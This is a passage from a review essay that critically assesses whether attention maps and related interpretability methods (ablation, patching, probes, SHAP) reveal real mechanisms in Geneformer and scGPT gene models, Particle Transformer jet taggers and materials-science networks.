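| Feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 8 | 0.0053 |
| Top 10 regulatory heads | 0.0000 |
| Top 20 regulatory heads | 0.0003 |
| Top 50 regulatory heads | 0.0021 |
| 10 random heads | 0.0029 |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 |

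In each layer, the attention step is followed by a small network called a feed-forward block. The three removals at the top of the table were drastic, and he confirmed that removing the feed-forward blocks changed the network's internal activity. If the score depended on the removed components, it should have changed at least slightly across 280 knockdowns. It stayed the same to four decimal places, as we would expect if he read it from layer 13. Even layer 13's own feed-forward block acts too late to affect the score, because it follows that layer's attention step. Removing the earlier block in layer 8 did lower the score.

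If so, these three null results don't show whether the model needs the components. The comparison between regulatory and random heads has the same problem. Agreement with TRRUST is generally highest in the later layers, so many of the regulatory heads probably come after the point where he read the score. About 72 per cent of all heads come before layer 13, so a random set of 20 would include about 14 that could affect the score. Random heads could therefore appear more important just because more of them come early enough.

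Removing random heads also had a small and inconsistent effect. Removing 20 lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.697, but removing 50 had practically no effect. In an earlier round with three random sets, only one produced a significant fall. The result seems to depend on which heads are in the set.

Kendiukhov checked that his interventions had an effect by measuring how much the model's output changed. Replacing the attention weights of ten regulatory heads with equal weights changed the output about 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads. He takes this as proof that the intervention worked and that the network is redundant. But it also shows that the model's own predictions depend more on the regulatory heads than on the random ones, which is nearly the opposite of his conclusion.

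A more basic problem with the measure is that the researcher, not Geneformer, predicts knockdowns by ranking genes by the model's layer 13 attention. The ablation tested whether one part of the network affects an attention map in another part. Testing whether the model uses the regulatory heads would require removing them and measuring the model's own predictions, such as its accuracy on hidden genes or its response to a simulated knockdown. The random heads used for comparison should come from the same layers as the regulatory ones.

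Even this test might find little, because other components could take over when 50 heads are missing. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a follow-up, reports that many components of such a model duplicate each other's work. The original study found a related problem when it used patching on scGPT. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the summed effects of patching single components differed from the total effect by more than measurement error could explain. Testing heads one at a time can therefore be misleading about which ones matter.

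### The missing positive control

Kendiukhov acknowledges that he has no decisive positive control, meaning a case in which the same procedure recovers regulation known to be present. Without one, the negative results could reflect a weakness of the test.

He replies that no method for inferring gene networks is accurate enough to serve as a genome-wide control. He also argues that the test is clearly sensitive. Gene-level features score up to 0.94, correcting for expression affects attention and correlation differently, some transcription factors show a signal, and the results differ between cell types.

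This is only a partial answer. The high score for gene-level features shows that knockdown effects are predictable, but not that the test would detect information about specific pairs. Gene-level features could also explain the differences between cell types, as he argues for RPE1. The signal for individual transcription factors is the most relevant of his points, but it is based on very few targets and may not concern attention.

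An imperfect method can serve as a positive control. One could take the real list of changed genes, add noise until it predicts only as well as attention does, and check whether including it improves the regression's predictions. A more realistic control would use the effects of each knockdown in RPE1 to predict the effects of the same knockdown in K562, since these effects should contain some information about what the knocked-down gene does. If adding them to the gene-level features improved the predictions and adding attention did not, the case against attention would be much stronger.

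### Other tests of the same models

The knockdown tests of attention described so far all concern Geneformer. A year earlier, Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025), in *scPRINT*, tested networks from both Geneformer and scGPT as competitors to their own model. They also included GENIE3, an older program that predicts each gene's expression from the other genes and needs no pretraining.

The results depended on which reference set of links was used to score the networks. On Omnipath, a large collection of published links, scGPT recovered 42 per cent more links than GENIE3, and scPRINT recovered 67 per cent more. For embryonic stem cells, the team used a stricter reference that counted a link only if the transcription factor bound DNA near the gene and perturbing the factor changed the gene's expression. On this reference, the networks from scGPT and Geneformer were sometimes worse than random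 guessing, and those from scPRINT were worse in a few cases. On the K562 screen, GENIE3 did best, scPRINT came second and Geneformer did poorly.

One result for scGPT closely resembles the problem with variance. The most connected genes in its networks were often transcription factors, as expected. But across 26 cell types, the links of these factors were not enriched for their experimentally identified targets.

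ScPRINT beat GENIE3 on the K562 screen only when Kalfon and colleagues chose its attention heads using half of the screen's own links. Choosing heads with Omnipath did not help. Finding contact heads in the protein models also required known contacts, but heads chosen using three proteins worked for many others. In scPRINT, each reference set of links led to different heads, so it is much less clear what a selected head represents.

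Kalfon and colleagues had an interest in showing that their model was better, and they had to adapt scGPT's procedure because it compares perturbed cells with control cells, while most of their data came from unperturbed cells. Kendiukhov's comparisons with TRRUST did not use the original procedure either. The attention networks that scGPT's developers proposed may therefore work better than these tests suggest, but they require a perturbation experiment.

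Attention has done better on a related problem. In *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026) used attention maps to predict which transcription factors cooperate when they bind. They added a term to the training objective that encourages the network to concentrate its attention on a few pairs, and report that this made the maps sparse and precise. The failure of attention in scGPT and Geneformer therefore does not show that it fails in every model of gene regulation.

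The two models may also contain more information about regulation than their attention shows. Kendiukhov leaves this open in *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*. A model that predicted the effects of new knockdowns well would have to contain some knowledge of regulation, wherever it was stored. But he cites a comparison in which none of five such models beat simple linear baselines on this task. Csendes and colleagues found that even the average of the training examples outperformed scGPT and another large model, scFoundation. Kendiukhov thinks the evidence leans towards current models lacking this knowledge.

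*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) later examined both models without relying on attention. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It found well-organised biological knowledge but very little about which genes regulate which. This makes it less likely that attention was simply the wrong place to look for regulatory knowledge. A regulatory signal could still exist in a form that this method does not separate into features. A linear probe trained on known targets could test for it, but it would have to beat a model that uses only variance, average expression and detection rate.

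## Particle decays in jet classifiers

Particle physicists train many of their networks on simulated collisions, so they know how every jet in the data began, whereas biologists have to score gene networks against incomplete lists of known links. A *jet* is a narrow spray of particles. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, protons collide at almost the speed of light and sometimes produce a heavy particle that decays at once. If that particle was moving fast, its decay products fly off close together and form a jet. Light quarks and gluons also produce jets, and these background jets are far more common. *Jet tagging* means using the particles in a jet to work out what started it.

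The top quark is a good test case because physicists know its decays well. It decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, which usually decays into two lighter quarks, so the jet has three dense cores, called *prongs*. The two prongs from the W boson have a combined mass of about 80 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), the mass of the W boson. Sometimes the W boson decays instead into a neutrino, which escapes the detector, and a charged lepton, here an electron or a muon. An energetic lepton that stands apart from the other particles is a strong sign of such a decay. An attention map that highlights the lepton or the prongs therefore looks like evidence that the network has learned physics.

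### The pair term in the Particle Transformer

Much of this work concerns the Particle Transformer. *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging* (Qu, Li and Qian, 2022) introduced it together with JetClass, a data set with 100 million simulated training jets of ten kinds. Each particle is an element of the input, and eight layers with eight heads each update the particles' vectors. Two further layers combine these into a single vector, from which the network predicts the kind of jet. Its accuracy on test jets was 0.861, compared with 0.1 for random guessing.

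The network adds a term *U* to the usual attention formula:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+U\right)V$$

A small side network computes *U* for every pair of particles from the logarithms of four quantities:

- the distance between the two particles' directions
- that distance multiplied by the smaller of their transverse momenta (momentum at right angles to the beam)
- the smaller transverse momentum as a share of the pair's total
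- the pair's combined mass, squared

Each head has its own values of *U*, which are the same in all eight layers. The query–key term, called the learned term below, has no physics built into it.

### Heads that find the lepton

In *Interpreting Transformers for Jet Tagging*, Wang, Gandrakota and colleagues (2024) examined the attention weights of the published network. Most were close to 0 or 1, so within a head each particle typically attended to at most one other particle. For top decays with a lepton, they measured the share of each final-layer head's attention that went to the lepton. For decays into several quarks, they divided each jet into smaller jets, one for each expected prong, and measured how much attention connected different prongs.

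Some trained heads put all their attention on the lepton, and others put none on it. Some connected only particles in different prongs, and others only particles in the same prong. Each of these extremes was more common in the trained network than in one with random parameters. Wang and colleagues counted all of them as evidence that the network learns relevant physics.

The comparison shows that training changed the attention, but a head with sharp attention could produce the extremes without distinguishing leptons from other particles. Suppose each jet has 40 particles, one of them a lepton. An untrained head that spreads its attention evenly gives the lepton 2.5 per cent. If a trained head puts all its attention on one particle in each jet, regardless of type, the lepton gets 100 per cent in one jet out of 40, on average, and zero in the rest. Both extremes are then more common than in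 the untrained head. Comparing attention to the lepton with attention to an equally energetic particle of another type would be more informative. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) consider it still unclear how faithfully such readings of attention reflect a transformer's computation.

### How many particles a head needs

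If each particle really needed only one other, the network should work almost as well when its heads can use only one. Wang and colleagues tried this, hoping to make the network faster. They kept only the highest attention scores and applied the softmax to those. The last column of the table shows roughly how many background jets the network rejects for each one it mistakes for a three-prong top jet, at a threshold that accepts half of the real top jets.

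| Particles a head can use | Accuracy | Background jets per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.770 | 2,384 |
| 2 | 0.798 | 4,219 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 7,813 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 20,619 |
| 20 | 0.859 | 29,412 |
| 30 | 0.860 | 33,898 |
| 128 (no limit) | 0.861 | 32,787 |

With a limit of one particle, the share of wrong answers rose from 13.9 to 23 per cent, and false alarms for top quarks became about 14 times as common. The network needed about 20 particles to come close to its full accuracy. The result for 30 is less informative because jets contain 30 to 50 particles on average, so that limit leaves many jets unchanged. Most attention weights are close to all or nothing, but the network also depends on the rest.

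### A small term that decides near-ties

A year later, in *Why is Attention Sparse in Particle Transformer?*, Legge, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the sharp attention came from the learned term or from *U*. In networks trained on JetClass, the learned term was almost always larger than *U*, often by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. This suggested that *U* "may not be essential", and leaving it out would save a lot of computation. To test this, they removed *U* by setting all the side network's parameters to zero, and accuracy fell from 0.861 to 0.405.

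The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so *U* can be tiny compared with the learned term and still matter. Suppose the learned term gives two particles scores of 1000 and 999.5, which produce attention weights of 0.62 and 0.38. If *U* adds 1 to the second score, about a thousandth of its learned value, the weights swap and the second particle contributes more. If the learned scores had been 1000 and 995, the same addition would have raised the second particle's weight only from 0.007 to 0.018. The size of *U* should therefore be compared with the gaps between the learned scores, not with the scores themselves.

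Legge and colleagues counted how often *U* changed which particle had the highest score. This happened in only 3.6 per cent of updates, where an update means one head drawing information into one particle. But each particle goes through 64 updates, one for each head in each layer. If every update had an independent 3.6 per cent chance of such a change, the probability that a particle would experience at least one is

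$$1-(1-0.036)^{64}\approx 0.90$$

The measured share was 85.4 per cent. The same arithmetic helps explain why limiting heads to one particle did so much damage. The highest weight was below 0.8 in only 0.88 per cent of updates, so these cases look negligible in a chart of all the weights. But 42.1 per cent of particles went through at least one such update (the formula gives 43 per cent), and later layers pass the effects on to other particles.

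The sharp pattern also depends on the training data. Legge and colleagues trained the same design on the Top Quark Tagging data set, which has two million jets. This network's attention was not all-or-nothing, and *U* was about as large as the learned term. The data set gives only the particles' energies and momenta, but a network trained on the same kind of information from JetClass still had sharp attention, so the limited inputs do not explain the difference. A physicist who studied only one of these networks could easily mistake its attention pattern for a property of top decays.

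### Switching *U* off and training without it

Qu and colleagues had already removed *U* in a different way, by training a new network without it. That network's accuracy was 0.849, only slightly below 0.861. This result is compatible with the fall to 0.405 because the two experiments measure different things.

Setting *U* to zero shows how much the trained network depends on it. The other parameters adapted to *U* during training, so after the ablation every layer passes unfamiliar activity to the next. Retraining tests whether a network can do the task without *U*, and it largely can, because *U* adds no new information. The side network computes *U* from the particles' energies and momenta, which the main network also receives, so a network trained without *U* can learn other ways to use them.

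Neither the retrained network's accuracy nor the ablated network's accuracy is enough to measure the value of the pair term, *U*. The retrained network's accuracy makes *U* look almost dispensable, but for three-prong top decays that network rejected only 17,699 background jets per false alarm, compared with 32,787 for the network with *U*. The ablated network's accuracy may exaggerate the information lost. Its average AUROC was still 0.897, compared with 0.988 for the full network, so some of its errors may have occurred because its scores shifted towards certain kinds of jet. A less disruptive test would give each pair the *U* value of another pair, which would keep the typical size of the term but remove its connection to the physics.

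Networks differ in whether and how they use the pair term. According to *This is SParTA* (2026), a later network called MIParT uses it as the attention score itself. *Assessing Parameter Redundancy in Transformers for Jet Tagging* (2026) mentions others that leave out explicit pair inputs.

### Particle types hidden in the masses

Legge and colleagues also found that, in a network that receives only energies, momenta and directions, heads attend to the lepton even in maps that leave out *U*. They concluded that the network can identify leptons without *U* and without receiving particle types as input.

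The maps without *U* are weaker evidence than they seem. They show the final layer of particle attention, and unless the team also removed *U* from the seven earlier layers, the particle vectors entering the final layer already contained the effects of *U*.

*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (Neeraj and Sarkar, 2026) identifies a different problem with the claim about particle types, which lies in the data. JetClass keeps the mass that the simulation assigned to each particle, and this mass can be calculated from the particle's energy and momentum. A muon has a mass of 0.106 GeV and the lightest charged hadron 0.140 GeV, while electrons and photons have practically none. The network can therefore recognise a muon from inputs that seem to describe only motion.

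Neeraj and Sarkar changed the energies so that every particle had zero mass, and accuracy fell from 0.746 to 0.640. The unfamiliar inputs may have caused part of this fall. Hidden particle types may not be the main reason the network recognises decays with a lepton. When only the muons lost their mass, accuracy fell by 0.016, and the largest loss was for Higgs bosons that decay into bottom quarks. Leptons from top decays are also easy to find because they are usually energetic and isolated, and masses cannot distinguish electrons from photons. Repeating the attention measurement on jets without masses would show how much the attention maps depend on this leak.

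They also report that a newer version of the software loads the published networks without a warning but computes attention differently. With that version, accuracy on 3,000 jets fell from 0.79 to 0.27, so anyone who repeats these experiments with it would get attention maps of a broken network.

### Six heads and two hundred random sets

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the attention heads that contribute most to a jet classifier's performance. They trained a smaller Particle Transformer, with four layers of four heads, to distinguish three-prong top jets from background jets. They used 200,000 jets from the Top Quark Tagging data set, and the network's AUROC was 0.979. They switched off each of the 16 heads in turn and selected the six whose removal most reduced the network's confidence in top jets. With only these six heads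 active, the AUROC was 0.953, or 97.3 per cent of the original.

The percentage makes the result look better than it is, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Given one top jet and one background jet, the full network ranks them in the wrong order 2.1 per cent of the time. The network with six heads does so 4.7 per cent of the time, more than twice as often.

Rai and Ganguly compared the six chosen heads with 200 random sets of six. The random sets had an average AUROC of 0.869, and eight of them did at least as well as the chosen set, which puts it at the 96th percentile. At that rate, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets would probably do as well. The chosen heads are a good selection, but the result does not show that these six in particular are the network's mechanism.

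The random sets may also be too easy to beat. Five of the six chosen heads are in the first two layers, while a random set has only three there on average. As with the ablations of Geneformer's heads, the random sets should have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. Only 96 sets do, so it would be feasible to test them all.

The score also needs a baseline without attention. The paper credits the best single head with its entire AUROC of 0.868, but a new linear probe trained on the average of the particles' vectors before any attention reached 0.918. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the ablated network keeps its old classifier. Still, much of the task clearly requires no exchange of information between particles. Measuring the AUROC with all 16 heads switched off would show how much the six heads add.

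The ranking of the heads was almost the same in five training runs, which the paper presents as evidence that the ranking reflects the task. Such close agreement is surprising because the four heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so the most important one should differ between independent runs. If the runs shared their starting parameters, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

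### Sources, relays and a very small denominator

The next table shows the roles that Rai and Ganguly assign to the six heads. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so L0H1 is the second head in the first layer. The last column gives the correlation, in top jets, between a head's attention and a measure that is high for energetic particles that are far apart.

| Head | Proposed role | Recovery score | Correlation with energetic, distant pairs |
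|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | main source | +4.25 | −0.09 |
| L0H2 | second source | −1.92 | +0.54 |
| L1H0 | relay | −1.13 | +0.37 |
| L1H1 | relay | −2.95 | −0.10 |
| L1H3 | relay | −2.48 | +0.51 |
| L3H3 | readout | +0.71 | +0.55 |

The main source, head L0H1, favours particle pairs that are close together, with low relative transverse momentum and low combined mass. A physicist would expect the opposite, because the decay products of a W boson form heavy pairs. Heads L1H0 and L1H3 do favour heavy pairs, but the paper describes them as relays that depend on L0H1. If that is right, choosing the most important head by how physical its attention map looks would give the wrong answer.

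The evidence for these roles is mixed. In the ablations, removing L0H1 reduced the network's confidence by 1.49 and removing L1H3 reduced it by 1.47, with uncertainties of about 0.05, so the two are equally important by that measure. The paper states that all three relays favour heavy pairs, but its correlations show that L1H1 behaves like L0H1. The main reason for ranking L0H1 above the rest is its recovery score from patching.

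For the patching experiment, Rai and Ganguly replaced particles in each jet with particles from another jet and ran the network on these corrupted jets. They then copied in one head's activity from the original jet. They measured the output as the logarithm of the predicted probability of "top" divided by that of "background", here called *L*. The recovery score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{original}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

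A score of 1 means that the patch restored the original output, and 0 means that it had no effect. But the average output was 0.021 for the original jets and 0.089 for the corrupted ones, so the denominator is only −0.068. *L* averages about 3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for background jets, so the corruption moved the average by about 1 per cent of the gap between them.

The changes in output for top jets and background jets probably cancelled out. An average of 0.021 is far too low for top jets alone, so the sample must have included many background jets. Mixing particles makes top jets look less like top jets and background jets look more like them, so the average can stay almost the same even if the output for every jet changes a lot.

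Dividing by −0.068 makes small effects look large and reverses their sign. The score of +4.25 for L0H1 means that the patch moved the average from 0.089 to −0.200, past the original value of 0.021. This left the average further from its original value than the corruption had, although the paper calls the result "super-recovery". The score of −2.95 for L1H1 means that the average rose to 0.290. Both changes are less than 5 per cent of the gap between top and background jets.

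Even the sign of the denominator may be unreliable. Because the two kinds of jet differ so much in *L*, the average over 2,000 jets has a standard error of about 0.07, as large as the denominator. The comparison uses the same jets before and after corruption, so the difference may have a smaller standard error, and Rai and Ganguly report that its sign was consistent across their sample. If the sign did change, every score would change sign too, but the heads would still fall into the same two groups.

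Corrupting jets in a second way, by swapping complete jets within a batch, gave smaller scores with the same signs. The paper attributes this to a smaller denominator, but that would by itself make the scores larger. The experiment also had no comparison group, because the ten heads outside the chosen set were never patched. The pattern of source, relay and readout might therefore appear in other sets of heads too.

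The evidence that L0H1 influences later heads is better. Patching L0H1 changed the later heads' internal activity by 1.19 to 1.45, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 for L0H2. These figures do not involve the small denominator, but they do not measure how much the predictions depend on that influence. Reporting the change in *L* separately for top and background jets would avoid the cancellation.

A sign problem also affects the paper's test of the four quantities behind *U*. Rai and Ganguly set each one to zero and recorded the change in average *L*, stating that a positive change means worse performance. They interpret the change of +4.44 from removing the quantity that combines distance and transverse momentum as serious harm, but the change of +2.69 from removing the momentum share as a slight improvement. Both changes are positive, so no single sign convention supports both readings. Average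 *L* can also rise because all jets look more like top jets, even if the network separates them just as well. The AUROC after each removal would show which quantities the network needs.

### Whether the network mainly detects the W boson

Rai and Ganguly also trained linear probes to predict standard jet measurements from the network's internal vectors. The probes predicted $C_2$, which is designed for two prongs, more accurately than $N_3$ and $C_3$, which are designed for three. The table gives the share of variation that the probes explained.

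| Measurement | Before any attention | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| $C_2$ (two prongs) | 0.670 | 0.945 |
| $N_3$ (three prongs) | 0.374 | 0.804 |
| $C_3$ (three prongs) | 0.303 | 0.672 |

Two of a top jet's three prongs come from the W boson, so they infer that the network mainly solves the easier problem of detecting the W boson.

$C_2$ also scored higher than $N_3$ before any attention layer, so it may be easier to calculate from a list of particles. The attention layers added 0.43 for $N_3$ and only 0.28 for $C_2$, although they closed a larger share of the remaining gap for $C_2$. To save computing time, the researchers calculated the three-prong measurements from only the 40 or 50 particles with the highest transverse momentum, while the network could use up to 200, which may have made these measurements harder to predict. Probes on an untrained network would show how much of the difference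 comes from the architecture.

The paper does check whether jet mass explains part of the pattern. With the effect of mass removed, another two-prong measurement, $D_2$, was still easier to read than $\tau_{32}$, a three-prong measurement of a different type (0.81 against 0.53). The check was not repeated for $N_3$ and $C_3$. In four of the six heads, however, attention differed more between top and background jets for three-prong patterns than for two-prong ones. The paper suggests that the network uses three-prong information to direct attention and then stores mostly two-prong information, but does not test this.

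A more direct test would be to give the network jets from W bosons alone, with the same momentum as the top jets. If the network mainly detects the W boson, it should classify many of these jets as top jets.

Neeraj and Sarkar went beyond probes by removing information and measuring the effect on predictions. They studied the larger, published network that receives only energies and momenta. Their method changes the network's final vector as little as possible while removing everything a linear probe could use to read a chosen measurement. As a null model, they removed the same number of dimensions, chosen at random.

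| Information removed | Fall in accuracy | Fall after random removal |
|---|---|---|
| All known jet measurements | 0.333 | 0.047 |
| Two-prong ratio $\tau_{21}$ | 0.170 | 0.054 |
| Number of particles | 0.144 | 0.053 |
| Three-prong ratio $\tau_{32}$ | 0.123 | 0.054 |

This is good evidence that the network uses information about both two and three prongs. It does not refute the claim about the W boson, because this network distinguishes ten kinds of jet, some with two prongs and some with three or four.

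The network's version of a physical quantity can still differ from the real one. Neeraj and Sarkar split one particle into two that travelled in the same direction and shared its momentum. This left the jet's real mass practically unchanged, but the mass that a probe read from the network shifted more than 400 times as much, with each shift measured relative to that quantity's normal spread. The network's estimate of mass therefore depends partly on the number of particles, even though it works well on ordinary jets.

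They also searched for individual features with sparse autoencoders, the method used on the gene models. Each feature had to affect the output, match a known measurement and reappear when they retrained the autoencoder. None of the 12,211 features tested in the last particle layer passed all three tests after correction for the number of features tested. In an early version, they compared each feature with random directions in the network's activity, and between 9 and 63 per cent of ordinary features passed a test that should have let through 5 per cent. Most random directions hardly affected the output, so almost any real feature looked important by comparison.

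### A photon that one head singles out

In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) examined OmniLearned, a transformer trained on more than a billion jets from seven data sets, and an attention map did lead them to an important part of the computation. When they added a single photon with 0.1 per cent of the jet's transverse momentum, which should hardly matter, the share of W jets that the network accepted fell from 80 to 54 per cent.

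The network collects information about the jet in a few summary elements. In one head, these gave 57 per cent of their attention to the added photon, while no other head in the main part of the network gave it more than 5 per cent. The researchers tested this head by patching. Restoring its output to the value for the original jet removed 58 per cent of the change in the W score. Unlike with the recovery scores for the top-quark network, the change to explain was large, averaging about 2.4 for W jets, and the researchers used absolute changes, which cannot cancel out. By patching, they also found another head, responsible for 19 per cent of the effect, that did not stand out in the attention map because it picked up the photon through other particles.

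OmniLearned was responding to a difference between two of its training data sets, not to anything about W bosons. JetClass and JetClass-II come from similar simulations, but JetClass-II includes weaker photons, and the network had also learned to predict which data set a jet came from. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues added a photon too weak to appear in JetClass, the probability the network gave to JetClass fell from 99 to 1.5 per cent, and nearly all the rest went to JetClass-II. An earlier model trained only on JetClass did not react to such photons. When the researchers removed three directions from OmniLearned's internal activity, its sensitivity to weak photons almost disappeared and its other responses hardly changed.

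## Attention over materials measurements

Materials scientists often want to know which part of a structure controls a property, such as which feature makes one spot on a film conduct heat worse than another. They can train a network to predict the property at each spot from an image, a spectrum or an X-ray pattern taken there. Each pixel or point on the spectrum is an input element, so researchers can lay the attention map directly over the measurement. These networks are often small, with as few as one attention layer, which avoids some of the mixing between inputs that makes large transformers hard to interpret. Scientists can also usually go back and measure the features that the map highlights.

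### Domain patterns in lead titanate films

Lead titanate (PbTiO<sub>3</sub>) is a ferroelectric, a material with a built-in electric polarization that a voltage can reverse. A lead titanate film divides into domains, regions in which the polarization points in one direction. In c-domains it points up or down through the film, and in a-domains it lies in the plane of the film. In *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2025) used attention to find which domains near a point affect how the polarization switches there.

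A microscope with a sharp tip applied a voltage to the film and recorded how the film moved in response. Sweeping the voltage up and down traces a loop. The measurements at each point gave four properties: the loop's area (the work needed to switch the film's polarization), its coercive voltage (where switching happens), its bias (how far it is shifted to one side) and the resonance frequency of the tip in contact with the film. The network predicted each property from a 9 × 9 pixel patch (about 100 nanometres wide) of the polarization map. It had one attention layer and a small feed-forward network, and it averaged the 81 resulting vectors to make its prediction.

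To get one score per pixel, the researchers averaged the attention weights that the pixel received from all pixels. This choice suits the design. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that pixel *i* gives to pixel *j*, and $V_j$ is the value vector of pixel *j*, then averaging the attention outputs gives

$$\frac{1}{81}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}V_j=\sum_j\Big(\frac{1}{81}\sum_i A_{ij}\Big)V_j$$

The term in brackets is the pixel's score. A feed-forward network comes between attention and averaging, so the score is not exactly the pixel's weight in the average, as it would be if averaging directly followed attention. The score also leaves out the size of the value vector.

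| Property | What the attention scores followed | Physical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance frequency | Walls between a- and c-domains, but not walls between two c-domains | Stiffness changes sharply at the first kind of wall and hardly at the second |
| Loop area and coercive voltage | The a-domains around the tip, especially when the tip was on a wall | Neighbouring domains affect switching |
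| Loop bias | Whether the c-domains pointed up or down | Built-in electric fields differ between the two directions |

Any network's attention may trace the domains to some extent, because the domains are in its input. But the maps for all four properties used the same patches, so the input alone cannot explain why the maps differ. Comparing them therefore gives better evidence than a single map. Some of the differences could still come from variation between training runs, and training several networks for each property would show how much.

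A further problem with the result for loop bias is that the polarization map was made by averaging over the same loops that supplied the properties, as Slautin and colleagues note. When a loop is shifted to one side, the film spends more of the sweep polarized in one direction, which changes the average. The central pixel may therefore predict the bias simply because both were calculated from the same loop. Slautin and colleagues attribute the high scores in the centre of the patches to the position of the tip, which is also plausible. A polarization image recorded separately from the loops would distinguish the two explanations.

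### SHAP values

Slautin and colleagues compared attention with SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the *n* input elements, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Let *v*(*S*) be the network's expected prediction when only the elements in the set *S* are known. Element *i* receives

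$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all elements. This is the average change in the prediction when element *i* becomes known, over every order in which the elements could be revealed. Suppose the average prediction is 10. It becomes 14 if only A is known, 12 if only B is known, and 20 if both are. A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is 6. B adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. Together they account for the rise from 10 to 20.

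With 81 pixels there are too many sets to try, so software approximates the sum. It also has to fill in the unknown elements, usually with values from other samples. If several peaks in a spectrum always move together, these substitutions can create combinations that no real material produces.

The team first tried both methods on artificial spectra with three peaks, where the network had to predict the height of the first peak. Both maps highlighted that peak. Over 500 spectra, the centre of the highlighted region correlated with the peak's true position at 0.97 for attention and 0.45 for SHAP. SHAP also gives a score to empty stretches of spectrum where other samples have their first peak, because these are informative too. This spreads the map out and may explain part of the gap. Unlike attention, SHAP also reflected the peak's height.

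Slautin and colleagues conclude that attention works much better for interpreting models in materials science than in language processing, although they accept that its fundamental limitations remain. They attribute the difference to simpler networks and a more direct link between structure and property. The first reason fits Serrano and Smith's finding that attention in language models was more trustworthy when the weighted vectors still belonged to single words. But the evidence for the claim is that attention agrees with SHAP and with known physics. The claim would be more convincing if attention had passed the tests it often failed in language processing, such as Jain and Wallace's shuffling of the weights.

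### What agreement with SHAP can establish

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agreement between explanation methods is a sensible standard. The researchers used attention and five other methods to rank the words of a text by importance, and measured agreement by rank correlation, as Jain and Wallace had. On a transformer, attention's agreement with the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, depending on the method and data set. But the agreement between two approximations of SHAP was only 0.04 to 0.18. Agreement was higher (0.39 to 0.55) between integrated gradients and the version of SHAP built on it, so a high score can simply reflect shared mathematics.

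Neely and colleagues advise researchers to stop judging attention this way and instead check whether explanations match human intuition. That would test plausibility, which does little to help a scientist looking for something unexpected.

Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues that a trained network has only one true ranking of its inputs, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that many methods compute different quantities, so they should not be expected to agree. The climate benchmark supports this objection, since a gradient can correctly show sensitivity while integrated gradients shows contributions.

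SHAP changes the input and records what happens to the output, so its agreement with attention is some evidence that attention explains the network faithfully. This agreement is not evidence of scientific validity, because both methods describe the same network and may highlight any confound it relies on.

### SPEAR's penalties on attention

Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, report a case in which attention and SHAP agreed on a map that the researchers themselves considered poor. They worked with X-ray diffraction patterns, in which each peak comes from a family of parallel planes of atoms. Crystallographers label the families with numbers in braces, such as {200}. In a cubic crystal with unit cells of edge length *a*, the peak {*hkl*} appears at an angle 2θ given by

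$$\sin\theta=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{h^2+k^2+l^2}}{2a}$$

where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays. A larger cell therefore moves every peak to a smaller angle.

In a test with a known target, the network had to predict the position of the {200} peak, which is not the strongest in the pattern. With ordinary attention, both the attention map and SHAP spread over nearly all the peaks and followed their intensity. Raghavan and colleagues see this as a failure to find the relevant peak. But the formula shows that a network could calculate the position of {200} from any other peak, so the map may accurately describe a network that did so.

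On artificial spectra, ordinary attention was clearly misleading. It spread over all three peaks, while SHAP showed that the prediction depended almost entirely on the third, whose height was the target. Slautin and colleagues had found the opposite on nearly the same test, although the two teams share members. One difference is that SPEAR's network uses learned attention weights to combine its final vectors, instead of taking a plain average. Attention's success in the earlier study therefore does not extend even to a closely related network.

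SPEAR adds two terms to the quantity that training minimises. The first concerns a temperature τ, which controls how concentrated the attention weights $\alpha_j$ are. If $z_j$ is the score of position *j*, then

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_\tau=\lambda_\tau(\log\tau-\log\tau_0)^2$$

A small τ concentrates attention and a large one spreads it. Training adjusts τ, and the penalty keeps it near a reference value $\tau_0$. The second term penalises differences between neighbouring positions:

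$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=\lambda_{\text{smooth}}\sum_j|\alpha_{j+1}-\alpha_j|$$

averaged over heads, spectra and the positions that give the attention. The constants $\lambda_\tau$ and $\lambda_{\text{smooth}}$ set the strength of each penalty. For five positions with weights 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, the sum is 2. If the two weights of 0.5 are next to each other, it is 1, and if all five weights are equal, it is 0.

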